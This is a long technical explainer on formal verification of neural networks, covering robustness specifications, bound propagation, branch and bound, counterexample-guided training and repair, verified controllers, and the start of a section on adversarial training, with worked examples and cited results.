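# Training neural networks against a verifier, and the risk of overfitting the checker

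## What does a verifier check, and in what ways can it be wrong?

Testing a neural network on examples shows only how it handles those examples. A verifier is a program that takes a trained network and a property, and tries to prove that the property holds for every input in a given set. For instance, the property might be that no slight change to a certain photograph will alter the network's answer. If the property fails, the verifier tries to find an input that violates it.

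Researchers first ran verifiers on networks after training. Since about 2018 they have also used them during training, either to find failing inputs for the network to learn from or to compute a number that training reduces. Networks trained this way pass verification far more often. They may have become more reliable, or they may only have become easier to verify. To tell which, we need to know exactly what a verifier checks. We start with image classifiers because most of the research concerns them.

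### The property

A classifier takes an input x (for an image, the list of its pixel values), computes a score for each possible class, and predicts the class with the highest score. These predictions can be accurate on average and still very brittle. Mądry and Kolter, in *Adversarial Robustness*, show a picture that a classifier labels "pig" with 91% confidence. When they add a pattern of noise multiplied by 0.005, the same classifier labels the picture "airliner" with 99% confidence. An attacker computes this noise from the network itself rather than choosing it at random. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example.

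The standard robustness specification says that one particular image has no adversarial examples near it. Write y for the correct class of image x, f_i for the score of class i, and ε for the perturbation radius, the largest change allowed to any single pixel value. The specification is then:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, and every class i other than y: f_y(x′) > f_i(x′).

‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest difference between the two images at any one pixel value. Every value may change by up to ε at the same time, each in its own direction. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a common radius is 2/255, or two brightness steps on a scale of 255. Each photograph has 3,072 colour values. If each value can take five settings, there are up to 5 to the power 3,072 altered versions of a photograph, a number with more than 2,000 digits and far too many to check one by one.

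*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) expresses the same specification as a condition on the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the wrong classes. The property holds if the margin is above zero everywhere in the region. An input in the region with a margin of zero or less is a counterexample.

Verifiers can check other properties too. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the general form, in which a verifier checks whether every input that meets a precondition leads to an output that meets a postcondition. Its example is ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field, in which a network takes five measurements of two aircraft's positions and speeds and advises one of them how to turn. One property is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if the other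 aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software could specify this property because they knew what correct behaviour was.

Nobody can write a proper specification by hand for "this is a picture of a pig". *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) notes that writing one over raw inputs is no easier than programming the classifier directly. The robustness specification avoids this problem by taking an image that a person has already labelled and extending the label to the image's immediate neighbours. This method is simple and useful, but several of the limits below follow from it.

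### An attack and a verifier bound the worst case from opposite sides

Both training and testing use a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the wrong answer. Robustness depends on the highest loss anywhere in the allowed region, and there are two ways to estimate it.

An attack searches the allowed region for the input with the highest loss. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at a random point in the region, computes the direction in which the loss rises fastest, takes a small step that way, moves back to the nearest allowed point if it has stepped outside, and repeats. PGD finds an actual input, so the loss there is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. If PGD finds no counterexample, one may still exist, because a longer or better search might have found it.

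A verifier works from the other direction and computes a number that the loss cannot exceed anywhere in the region. The truth lies between:

loss found by the attack ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ the verifier's bound.

The bounds are reversed for the margin, where lower is worse, so the verifier supplies the lower bound. *E-Globe* (2026) describes a verifier that works on both bounds at once and stops as soon as either is conclusive. A negative upper bound on the margin yields a counterexample, and a positive lower bound certifies robustness.

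The gap between the bounds can be large. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) used more than 22 years of processor time to measure it in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. One of their networks, a small one for recognising handwritten digits, had two hidden layers of 100 neurons and was adversarially trained, meaning that it learned from the failing inputs PGD found. Its error on unaltered test images was 3.33%. At a radius of 0.1, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, PGD raised the error to 15.86%. The best approximate verifier in the family they studied could prove only that the error was no higher than 61.59%. An exact method narrowed the range to between 16.25% and 34.37% before reaching its time limit of 3,600 seconds.

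A second network had the same layout but was trained with a verifier's bound in the loss, which is called certified training. For this network, PGD gave an error of 13.39%, the approximate verifier gave 17.24%, and the exact method finished and gave 14.45%. The approximate verifier was therefore quite accurate here, though it had been nearly useless on the first network. The second network was also slightly more robust at this radius, since its exact error is below the lowest possible error for the first.

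### One bound by hand

The cheapest way to compute a verifier's bound is interval bound propagation (IBP), which carries a lowest and a highest possible value for each neuron through the network. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBENCH*, illustrate it with a toy network:

y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), with x₁ and x₂ both between −1 and 1.

ReLU, the most common nonlinear step in the networks that verifiers handle, replaces a negative number with zero and leaves any other number alone. The calculation goes through the network from the inside out:

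1. x₁ + x₂ lies in [−1, 1] + [−1, 1] = [−2, 2].
2. ReLU(x₁ + x₂) lies in [0, 2], since everything below zero becomes zero.
3. y lies in 2 − [0, 2] = [0, 2].

These three lines prove that y is at least 0 for infinitely many inputs. The interval is also exact here, because y reaches 0 when both inputs are 1 and reaches 2 when both are −1.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) usually doesn't give exact bounds. For example, suppose the margin m = 0.75 + ReLU(x) − x must stay above zero for x between −1 and 1. It does, because the last two terms cancel for positive x, leaving 0.75, and m is higher for negative x. But IBP puts ReLU(x) in [0, 1] and −x in [−1, 1], so it bounds m by [−0.25, 2.75]. The lower bound combines ReLU(x) = 0, which requires x ≤ 0, with −x = −1, which requires x = 1. No input satisfies both, so the apparent violation is a spurious counterexample, which exists only in the verifier's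 approximation.

IBP is one example of a relaxation, an easier problem whose answer is at least as bad as the network's true worst case. Better relaxations keep track of how quantities depend on each other. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes the usual one for ReLU. If a neuron's input can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, the neuron is "unstable", and the verifier replaces the graph of ReLU with the region between two straight lines. The upper line runs from (l, 0) to (u, u). The lower line passes through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 that the verifier can choose. The area between these lines and the true graph is the relaxation error. If the range does not cross zero, ReLU is already a straight line over that range, so there is no error. In the toy example, choosing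 slope 1 gives ReLU(x) ≥ x and hence m ≥ 0.75.

Every relaxed problem includes all the outputs the network can produce, plus some it cannot. If the whole set satisfies the specification, the real outputs do too. If some output in the set violates the specification, it may be one the network cannot produce. A loose relaxation can therefore cause false alarms, where the verifier fails to prove that a robust network is robust, but it cannot cause false passes.

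### Sound, complete, and the price of both

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the standard definitions of soundness and completeness for a verifier that may answer "true", "false" or "unknown". The verifier is sound if every property it calls true is true, and complete if it answers "true" for every property that is true. Neither guarantee means much alone, because a program that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "true" is complete. Szász and colleagues note that an attack becomes a complete verifier, though not a sound one, if "found nothing" is taken to mean "true", since it cannot find a counterexample when none exists.

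A verifier that relies on a relaxation alone is sound and incomplete. The usual way to restore completeness is branch and bound, which *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes as splitting the problem whenever the relaxed verifier raises a false alarm, since the relaxation is more precise on the smaller pieces. The toy margin m shows how this goes, even with plain intervals:

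- For x in [−1, 0], ReLU(x) is 0 and −x lies in [0, 1], so m lies in [0.75, 1.75]. That half is proved.
- For x in [0, 1], the interval for m is [−0.25, 1.75]. That half needs another split.
- For x in [0, 0.5] and for x in [0.5, 1], the interval is [0.25, 1.25] both times, and the proof is complete.

Practical verifiers for ReLU networks often split on unstable neurons instead of on inputs. One branch assumes that the neuron's input is negative and the other that it is positive, so the neuron is linear in each branch and adds no relaxation error. Once a verifier has split every unstable neuron, the answer is exact. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) contrasts a relaxed verifier, which needs a fixed number of passes through the network, with a complete one, which may need 2^s times that work in the worst case, where s is the number of unstable neurons it has to resolve.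 Forty such neurons can produce about a trillion branches. Good verifiers discard most branches early, but no known method avoids the exponential worst case, and the problem is NP-complete.

In practice, everybody sets a time limit, so even a complete verifier leaves some questions open. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the annual competition for these tools, which defines a single task as a network, a property and a timeout. One task might be one digit image with one radius. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for running out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The best tools in 2026 again combined linear relaxations with branch and bound on graphics processors.

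A verifier's claim that a property is violated is easier to trust than a claim that it holds, because the organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it and looking at the output. A claim that the property holds has no equally easy check, and Ladner and colleagues name machine-checkable proofs from the tools as a longer-term goal.

### Four sources of blind spots

A network can satisfy its checker without becoming robust, and *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) makes this idea precise for attacks. The true adversarial risk, L, is the average over the data of the worst loss near each input. L̂ is the average loss at the inputs that a particular attack finds. L̂ can never be higher than L, and the paper calls the difference L − L̂ the model's "obscurity" to that attack. Training can lower L̂ by removing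 failures or by only making them harder to find.

Overfitting the checker means that training improves the checker's verdict without improving the property that the verdict stands for. A sound verifier computes an upper bound on L, so training that lowers the bound to some value guarantees that L is no higher than that value, however the training did so. Training against an attack gives no such guarantee. But the guarantee covers only L, and people want more from a classifier than a low L. A checker can have blind spots, which are kinds of failure that it passes, for four different reasons.

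**An attack can miss a failure.** Zhou and colleagues deliberately trained networks to contain 206 counterexamples that standard attacks did not find. A sound verifier avoids this problem because its proof covers every input in the region.

**The specification omits the failure.** A proof covers only inputs inside the specified region. Rotating or shifting an image slightly can change many pixel values by much more than ε, although a person would hardly notice. Mądry and Kolter cite work in which rotation and translation alone fooled the best vision models of the time. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the usual certificates are unlikely to cover such changes.

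Cullen and colleagues point out a second omission, which is easier to overlook. A certificate gives a distance within which the predicted class will not change, but it does not show that the prediction is correct. Their extreme example is a worthless classifier that gives the same answer for every input, yet can get a certificate for every prediction. Benchmarks avoid the problem by using images with known labels and counting only correct predictions. In actual use, the correct label is unknown, and an input that an attacker has already altered can get a certificate for the wrong class.

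*Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) argues that the narrow specification is worth proving. Robustness to small changes is a minimal requirement for safe use where security matters, and a proof ends the cycle in which new attacks keep defeating new defences. This seems right, since a network that a change of two brightness steps can fool isn't ready for anything harder. But a network that meets this requirement may still fail others.

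**The verifier can be wrong.** Even when a verification method is sound in theory, the program that implements it can have bugs. It may also model the network with exact real numbers, although the network in use rounds its results. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools had at least one answer counted as an incorrect result or a missing counterexample.

**The checked inputs do not represent those the network receives in use.** The specification covers small regions around chosen images, usually from a training or test set, and the next image the network receives may lie in none of them. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that a specification would ideally cover exactly the inputs the network will receive in operation, but that set usually has no precise mathematical definition, so people approximate it with small regions around each known example.

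For handwritten digits the approximation is poor. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) gives the example of an image of the digit 1. The closest other 1 in the training set differs from it by 0.5294 at the most different pixel, but an adversarial example is only 0.2 away. A valid certificate must therefore stop short of 0.2, so it cannot include any other training image of a 1. A better verifier would not help, because the problem is in the specification. Geng and colleagues found that regions around the training images covered 0% of the test images, which they call an "overfitted specification". They propose describing the region by which neurons are active instead of by pixel distance. For the same digits, such a specification covered up to 84% of the test images. However, it depends on the network under test, so it is harder to say in advance what a proof means for the picture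 itself.

Soundness helps with only the first of these four problems. It guarantees that no input in the stated region breaks the stated rule, but someone still has to choose the rule and the images, and write the program.

### Certified accuracy and adversarial accuracy

Two figures summarise a network's robustness on a test set. Adversarial accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly both with and without a given attack. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust at radius ε. The true share of robust images is at most the adversarial accuracy and, if the verifier is sound, at least the certified accuracy. For the same network, a stronger attack can lower the adversarial accuracy, and a better verifier or more running time can raise the certified accuracy.

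How much this matters shows in two CIFAR-10 networks from the 2026 competition, both products of certified training at a radius of 2/255. The organisers' report lists results for 10,000 test images each, from the winning verifier with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image:

| Network | Correct on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Highest possible robust share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
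| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| Wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |

The last column adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy, as if every unresolved image were robust. The standard network has a much higher certified accuracy, but the verifier timed out on more than twice as many images for the wider network. The ranges from certified accuracy to the last column overlap so much that the wider network could be more robust.

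A certified accuracy of 66.04% represents 6,604 separate proofs, each about one region around one image. Uesato and colleagues make the same point about adversarial risk in general, that it certifies a model at a fixed set of points and not as a whole. The figure is only a statistical estimate for a new photograph, and a fair one only if the photograph comes from the same kind of source as the test images. Running the verifier on the new photograph may take a quarter of an hour or end in a timeout. Without a known label, even a successful run proves only that the network's answer is stable.

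## How are a verifier's counterexamples fed back into training?

When a verifier rejects a network, it can often return an input on which the network breaks the specification. The obvious next step is to add that input to the training data with the right answer, train again and verify again. Computer scientists first used this procedure to write ordinary programs automatically, and they call it counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS). For a neural network it goes as follows:

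1. Train the network on the data.
2. Run the verifier. If it proves the specification, stop.
3. If it returns a counterexample, pair that input with a correct output and add the pair to the data.
4. Go back to step 1, keeping all the earlier pairs.

### Two rounds by hand

Suppose a network has to estimate a car's braking distance from its speed. If the car slows by 5 metres per second every second, it needs v²/10 metres to stop from v metres per second. The specification requires the estimate to be within 8 metres of the true distance for every speed from 0 to 40 metres per second. The network is a small ReLU network, so its graph is made of straight line segments. Assume that training makes the graph pass through every training point, with a straight line between neighbouring points. The training data start with two points, 0 metres at speed 0 and 160 metres at speed 40.

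In round 1, the trained network is f(v) = 4v. The verifier returns the counterexample v = 30, where the network's estimate is 120 metres and the true distance is 90. Adding the pair (30, 90) to the training data and retraining gives f(v) = 3v + 4·ReLU(v − 30).

In round 2, the network is correct at v = 30, but the verifier returns the counterexample v = 15, where the estimate is 45 metres and the true distance is 22.5 metres. Adding the pair (15, 22.5) to the training data and retraining gives f(v) = 1.5v + 3·ReLU(v − 15) + 2.5·ReLU(v − 30).

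The next verifier run succeeds. On a straight piece that spans h metres per second, the largest error is h²/40, so pieces of 15, 15 and 10 have errors of at most about 5.6 metres. This bound holds for every speed in the range, although the data contain only four. The guarantee comes entirely from that last run. If step 2 used an attack instead of a verifier, the loop would stop when the attack found no counterexample, which would not prove that none exists.

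### What to add

Step 3 needs a correct output, which the verifier doesn't supply. In the braking example, it comes from a formula. For the robustness specification, the altered image keeps the original's label. Wei, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Building Verified Neural Networks for Computer Systems with Ouroboros*, trained a network to predict a key's position in a sorted database. Their specification limits the error for every possible key, including keys not in the database. The sort order determines the correct answer for those keys too.

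Other specifications permit many outputs, and nobody knows which is best. In *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks*, Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin (2024) choose the permitted output closest to the one the network gave. In their example, a tiny network must never give a positive output for an input of zero or less, but it outputs 10 at −3. The closest permitted output is 0, so they add the pair (−3, 0) to the training data. This disturbs the network as little as possible, but it puts the training target on the edge of what the rule allows, so a slight upward error breaks the rule again.

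Training on a single corrected counterexample may change the network very little elsewhere, so Zavatteri and colleagues also add neighbours, made by adding random noise to the corrected pair and keeping the results that satisfy the rule. They tried this on networks that take 28 facts about a room and rate how suitable eight household actions are for a robot. One rule was that mopping the floor must be the least suitable action when a child is within 0.6 metres. In each round the verifier returned up to 50 counterexamples, and they added 20 neighbours for each. All 15 runs, which covered five network shapes and three learning rates, ended in a proof after 16 to 65 rounds. The error on test data hardly changed.

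A second rule, that mopping near a person must never score higher than mopping near an animal, was harder for some of the networks. Twelve of the 15 runs ended within 11 rounds, but the slowest took 136 rounds and more than 14 hours, and its test error rose from 0.060 to 0.161. By then the loop had added 118,480 pairs to an original dataset of 11,050, so the network was learning mostly from invented data. Some loss of accuracy was unavoidable because 2.7% of the original examples violated the rule. The networks were also small, with at most 100 hidden neurons.

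The loop can also add a whole region instead of individual points by training on a bound that covers every input in the region, but this requires more from the verifier.

### Spurious counterexamples

If a verifier returns a spurious counterexample, running the network on that input reveals the error, because the actual output is permitted. If the training loop skips this check and only trains the network to produce a permitted output at that point, there is nothing to correct. The verifier may then return the same point again, and the loop stalls even though the network may already satisfy the specification. The usual remedy is to make the verifier's approximation more precise and verify again before retraining.

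Pulina and Tacchella built an early version of this in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010). Their network predicted one coordinate of the position of a robot arm's tip from the arm's six joint angles. The verifier replaced each hidden neuron's smooth curve with a staircase of boxes, and used smaller boxes whenever a counterexample proved spurious. In the training data the coordinate always lay between −0.35 and 0.35 metres. The network was supposed to stay in that range for all joint angles, but the verifier found real counterexamples for limits of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.55 metres. It first proved the network safe at 0.575 metres, after 11 passes and about six seconds.

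Pulina and Tacchella also trained on the spurious counterexamples. They reasoned that such an input marks a "weak spot", where a slightly less precise network would break the limit. Adding the input with its exact right answer, rather than just a permitted one, can move the network's output further from the limit. According to a blog post about the paper, *Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"* (2016), the retrained networks kept closer to the safe range. The post also describes how small the case was. The network had three hidden neurons and 141 training examples, and training took 0.64 seconds, so repeating it in every round added almost no time. An engineer could also keep an output within fixed limits by simply cutting it off at those limits.

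### When the loop ends, and when it cycles

If the loop ends and the verifier is sound, the network satisfies the specification. But the loop may not end. In the braking example, it would repeat itself if, to save memory, it kept only the two original points and the latest counterexample. In round 2, the point at speed 15 would then replace the one at 30. The new network's estimates would form a straight line from speed 15 to speed 40, giving 105 metres at speed 30, which is 15 too many. The verifier would return 30, which would replace 15, and training would produce the same network as in round 1. The loop would alternate between these two networks forever. Something similar can happen when the loop keeps all the pairs but the network is too small to fit them, or when training stops before the network fits them.

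The verifier might keep finding new counterexamples even if the network fits every earlier one. Suppose, however, that each retrained network satisfies the specification at every earlier counterexample with a margin of at least m, and that this margin changes by at most L per unit of input. Then no later counterexample can lie within m/L of an earlier one. A bounded input set has room for only finitely many points that far apart, so the loop must end. In the braking example, m is 8 and L is 4, so counterexamples must be more than 2 metres per second apart and there can be fewer than 20 of them. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee either number, because fitting a new point can leave an old one with almost no margin or make the network steeper.

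Proofs that the loop ends exist only for models simpler than full neural networks. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, study a version in which each round minimises an objective such as the training loss while requiring the model to satisfy the specification at every counterexample found so far. They prove that this version ends for linear regression, linear classifiers and single ReLU neurons, but may not end for ReLU networks with an unbounded input set. They also show that the guarantee fails in general if the verifier may return any counterexample instead of the worst one. It remains an open question whether the loop always ends for full networks with bounded input sets, which is the most important case in practice and includes the robustness specification and the ACAS Xu properties.

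Zavatteri and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing from learning theory that the number of examples needed is finite, so their loop ends with high probability. This conclusion doesn't seem to follow, because such results limit the average error on randomly drawn examples, while a verifier rejects a network for a single failure, however rare.

Boetius and colleagues found that stopping at the first counterexample was consistently faster than searching for the worst one, even though the theory requires the worst one. This held both on ACAS Xu networks and on a digit classifier. Using the worst counterexample often led to fewer rounds, but finding it took too long to make up for this. It doesn't always reduce the number of rounds, though. In the braking example, the worst counterexamples would be 20, 10 and 30, which takes three rounds instead of two. A fast attack can save more time by supplying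 counterexamples until it finds no more. The verifier then searches for any that remain and gives the final proof.

The loop seems to work best on networks with few inputs. Wei and colleagues used it to train verified networks for five computer-systems tasks, and the networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones. Choosing extra training data from the specification, and rejecting obviously bad networks before fully verifying them, made the loop 2.8 times as fast on average. For a database index with 145,000 keys, the loop produced a verified network in four hours, while training the same network with a verifier's bound in the loss had not finished after 24 hours. Wei and colleagues point out that their tasks usually have fewer than a dozen inputs, so the space that could contain counterexamples is small.

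### Do the gains reach failures that were not added?

A network might learn the correct answers to its counterexamples and still fail on similar inputs. Testing for this requires keeping some of the failures out of training. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, did so with a network that finds cars in pictures of roads. They generated the pictures by placing 36 car models on 35 backgrounds and varying properties such as position, brightness and contrast. Because the generator set each car's position, every picture came with its correct answer. Their search only sampled pictures, so it could not prove that none would fail.

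Precision is the share of the network's detections that match a real car, and recall is the share of real cars that it detects. After training on 1,500 pictures, the network scored about 98% on both measures for 750 ordinary test pictures. The team then searched for pictures on which precision or recall was below 75%. They collected 1,500 such failures with each of four search methods, then trained on half of each set and tested on the other half.

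The original network had a precision of 64% and a recall of 76% on withheld failures from all four search methods combined. Ordinary augmentation, which crops, flips and blurs existing pictures, raised these to 70% and 81%. Training on counterexamples raised precision to 77–80% and recall to 79–88%, depending on the search method. The gains also carried over between methods. For example, training on failures from random search raised precision from 37% to 59% on failures from a more targeted search.

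So the network learned something general about its failures. The experiment did not include a network trained on 750 extra ordinary pictures from the same generator, so it is less clear how much of this came from using failures in particular. Fresh pictures of any sort might have helped more than altered copies of old ones.

Dreossi and colleagues also repeated the process, searching for new failures of the best network after each round. The table gives precision on the withheld half of each search's failures, with the best network from each round:

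| Network | Failures from search 1 | Failures from search 2 | Failures from search 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.6% | – | – |
| After round 1 | 82.0% | 59.2% | – |
| After round 2 | 86.5% | 82.2% | 53.1% |
| After round 3 | 83.8% | 81.0% | 87.9% |

Each round improved the network on the type of failure it had just trained on, and it kept most of its earlier gains. Each new search also found pictures on which the improved network did badly. The low scores on these pictures are weak evidence of how common such pictures are, because the search selected them for being failures. The search times are better evidence, since the three rounds took about 6, 14 and 26 hours, and the team gave up on a fourth after more than 50. Failures were evidently getting harder for random search to find, which Dreossi and colleagues call an informal measure of increasing assurance. This measure applies only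 to pictures that their generator can make, and they left real photographs for later work.

They also recorded patterns in the failures, such as the network missing white cars driving away on forest roads. Restricting the search to such patterns produced 329 failures in 10,000 tries, compared with 103 for random search. Training on 250 of the resulting pictures gave roughly the same accuracy as training on 750 from the other methods. *VERIFAI* (2019), a toolkit for testing systems that contain machine learning, later included this kind of search and retraining as a standard function.

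### Repairing a trained network

Network repair tries to remove a known fault from a trained network without damaging its other behaviour. In *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) count a repair as successful if the remaining fault rate and the loss of accuracy both stay within set limits. Their method, SHARPEN, estimates which neurons contribute most to the wrong outputs, then tries changes to those neurons' weights. The repaired network typically loses less than 2% accuracy. But SHARPEN measures the fault on a set of test inputs, so it doesn't prove that the fault is gone for other inputs.

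Other methods do give proofs, and what they prove depends on whether they repair points or regions. Suppose a repair to the braking network after round 1 may change only the two output weights, a and b, in f(v) = a·v + b·ReLU(v − 30). At any fixed speed, the output is linear in a and b, so the specification becomes 14.5 ≤ 15a ≤ 30.5 at speed 15 and 152 ≤ 40a + 10b ≤ 168 at speed 40. A standard linear-programming solver can quickly find a solution, such as a ≈ 2.03 and b ≈ 7.1. The outputs at those two speeds are now provably within the specification, but the estimate at speed 30, which was exact before the repair, is now 61 metres, which is 29 too few. Meeting the specification at speed 30 as well requires a to be at least 2.73, while speed 15 requires it to be at most about 2.03. No choice of these two weights satisfies both conditions, so the network needs another neuron.

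A region repair must make the network correct on every input in the region. This is possible in principle for ReLU networks because they are linear on each of many pieces of the input space. If the specification is also linear, such as one score being higher than another, it holds on a whole piece if it holds at the piece's corners. Repairing the region therefore only requires repairing a finite list of corners.

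One difficulty is that changing a weight in an early layer can move the boundaries between pieces. PRDNN, one of the methods that Sun and colleagues discuss, avoids this by using two copies of the weights, one to determine which neurons are active and another to compute the values. The repair changes only the second copy, so the pieces stay where they are and the problem remains a linear program. A greater difficulty is that the number of pieces grows very fast with the number of inputs. Boetius and colleagues note that this approach guarantees that the repair will finish, but only for two-dimensional input spaces.

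### ART: training on regions and splitting them

*ART* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) handles regions with more inputs by training on a verifier's bounds. The loss measures how far the worst output the bounds allow is from satisfying the specification. When the loss reaches zero, the specification holds on the whole region. However, loose bounds make the loss misleading, so training adjusts the network to fix violations that don't exist.

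Their small example is a network that takes an object's speed and direction relative to a car and computes one score for reporting the object and another for ignoring it. Stationary or approaching objects in front of the car must score higher for "report". Over that whole region, interval bounds allow a "report" score as low as −4.25 and an "ignore" score as high as 7.625, an apparent violation of 11.875. Splitting the region in half along both inputs gives four boxes, and the worst of them has an apparent violation of 9.125. Together the boxes cover the same inputs as the original region, so at least 2.75 of the original figure was spurious.

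ART alternates between adjusting the weights to reduce the loss and splitting the boxes with the largest loss. In the small example, 11 rounds of training and 76 boxes were enough for a proof.

Lin and colleagues applied ART to the 45 ACAS Xu networks, 36 of which earlier work had found to violate at least one of their safety properties. ART produced provably safe versions of all 36 with splitting and of 34 without it. Average accuracy was 96.1% with splitting and 94.5% without. Accuracy here means agreement with the original networks on randomly sampled inputs, because the original training data are not public. Some disagreement with the 36 faulty networks could therefore be an improvement. On another benchmark, which involves predicting collisions between two vehicles, ART did not achieve a full proof. The trained network met 481 of 500 properties, compared with 328 for the original, and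 accuracy fell from 99.9% to 96.8%.

Lin and colleagues also trained eight of the ACAS Xu networks on counterexamples from a separate verifier. They stopped after 20 passes through the data because they saw no further improvement. Most of the networks still violated their properties, and some had lost a lot of accuracy. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that counterexamples are a poor basis for training safe networks. That conclusion may be too general, since Boetius and colleagues later repaired ACAS Xu networks with counterexamples. Their training required the network to satisfy the specification at each counterexample, whereas Lin and colleagues added the violations to the loss, where they compete with accuracy.

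### Controllers and Lyapunov functions

The loop has often been used in control, where a network, called the controller, steers a physical system such as a drone. The system's state is a list of numbers, such as its position and speed. The controller reads the current state x and chooses an action, and the laws of motion then determine the next state, g(x). The usual aim is stability, meaning that the system returns to a target state x* after a disturbance.

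Following every possible path of the system would take forever. A Lyapunov function makes this unnecessary. It assigns each state a number V(x), rather like an energy, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial on using a leading verifier for such problems, require V to fall by at least a fixed fraction κ in each step:

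V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x).

After t steps, V is then at most (1 − κ)^t times its starting value, so it shrinks towards zero and the system approaches the target.

This argument works only if the condition holds at every state the system passes through, so the condition must hold over a whole region. For example, suppose a system's state is a single number x and its next state is 1.5x + u, where u is a push between −1 and 1 set by the controller. Without a push, the distance from the target at 0 grows by half in each step. The controller sets u = −x when x is between −1 and 1, and otherwise pushes towards 0 with full force. If the system starts at 1.5, V(x) = |x| decreases at every step, with next states of 1.25, 0.875 and 0.4375. But if it starts at 2.5, it moves to 2.75 and then to 3.125, and never returns. Tests that start between −1.5 and 1.5 would all succeed, so they would not reveal this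 failure.

The system must also stay inside the region where the condition holds, so Li and colleagues choose a box B of states and a threshold ρ. The verifier must then prove that, for every x in B, either V(x) is at least ρ, or V falls by the required fraction and the next state is still in B. If the proof succeeds, a system in B with V below ρ can never leave that set and must approach the target. In the example, κ = 0.1 and ρ = 1.6 meet these conditions for the box from −3 to 3.

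Usually both the controller and V are neural networks, and the loop trains them together:

1. The learner adjusts both networks to reduce any violation of the condition at a stored set of states.
2. The verifier searches the whole box for a state that violates the condition.
3. That state joins the stored set, and the learner starts again.

Training on a counterexample doesn't require a correct output, because the condition itself gives the size of the violation. But retraining can't remove every counterexample. In the example, the state 2.5 moves to at least 2.75 under any permitted push, so the region has to become smaller.

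Some projects use the same loop without the final proof. Clavière, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan (2019), in *Trajectory Tracking Control for Robotic Vehicles Using Counterexample Guided Training*, trained networks to keep simulated cars and four-rotor drones close to a set path. A slower, conventional controller provided the correct actions. A search based on random sampling and gradient descent then looked for paths on which the network failed, and these became new training examples. The loop ended when the search found no more failures within its computing budget, so the final controller is well tested but has no guarantee.

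Another way to prove properties of a controller that learns by trial and error is to divide its states into boxes. The network receives only the limits of the current box, so it must choose the same action everywhere in that box. A verifier can then treat the system as a finite map of boxes and possible moves between them. Where a property fails, the designer splits the boxes involved and continues training. The size of the network hardly affects verification, because the verifier needs only the network's action in each box. But the number of boxes can grow very quickly when the state consists of many numbers.

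Early work on neural Lyapunov functions used general-purpose logic solvers as verifiers, and these usually scale poorly to systems with many state variables. The verifier in the 2026 tutorial, α,β-CROWN, can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. The loop has produced verifiable controllers, including one for a quadrotor that moves in two dimensions.

Even so, Li and colleagues conclude that training networks that a verifier can handle is still difficult with counterexamples alone. Training typically needs a specially designed starting point, and the finished network may still be hard to verify. This may be because a counterexample affects training only until the network satisfies the condition at that state, even barely, so the loop doesn't reward a wider margin. The verifier has to prove the condition for whole boxes of states, and it must split them repeatedly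 where the margin is thin.

Li and colleagues recommend putting the verifier's bounds on these boxes into the loss, splitting boxes where the bounds stay too loose, and keeping the counterexamples as a safeguard. On the two-dimensional quadrotor, this produced a network that took a fifth as long to verify as one trained on counterexamples. On Wei and colleagues' database index, the counterexample loop worked much better than a bound-based loss. The two comparisons used different tasks and different bound-based losses, so they don't show which approach is better in general.

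## What happens when the checker is only an attack?

Verifiers are slow, so most researchers who want a robust image classifier run the counterexample loop with an attack instead of a verifier. In this version, called adversarial training, the attack alters every batch of training images just before the network updates its weights. The program then discards the altered images, because the next pass through the data (an epoch) will need new ones. The loop ends after a set number of epochs rather than with a proof.

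Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, write the goal as

minimise over θ: Σ_i max ℓ(f_θ(x_i + δ), y_i), where each max is over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here θ stands for the network's weights, δ for the change to image x_i, y_i for the correct label and ℓ for the loss. Training uses the loss that the attack finds instead of the exact maximum, and that loss can fall while the true maximum stays high.

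### One step or many

The cheapest attack in common use is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ).

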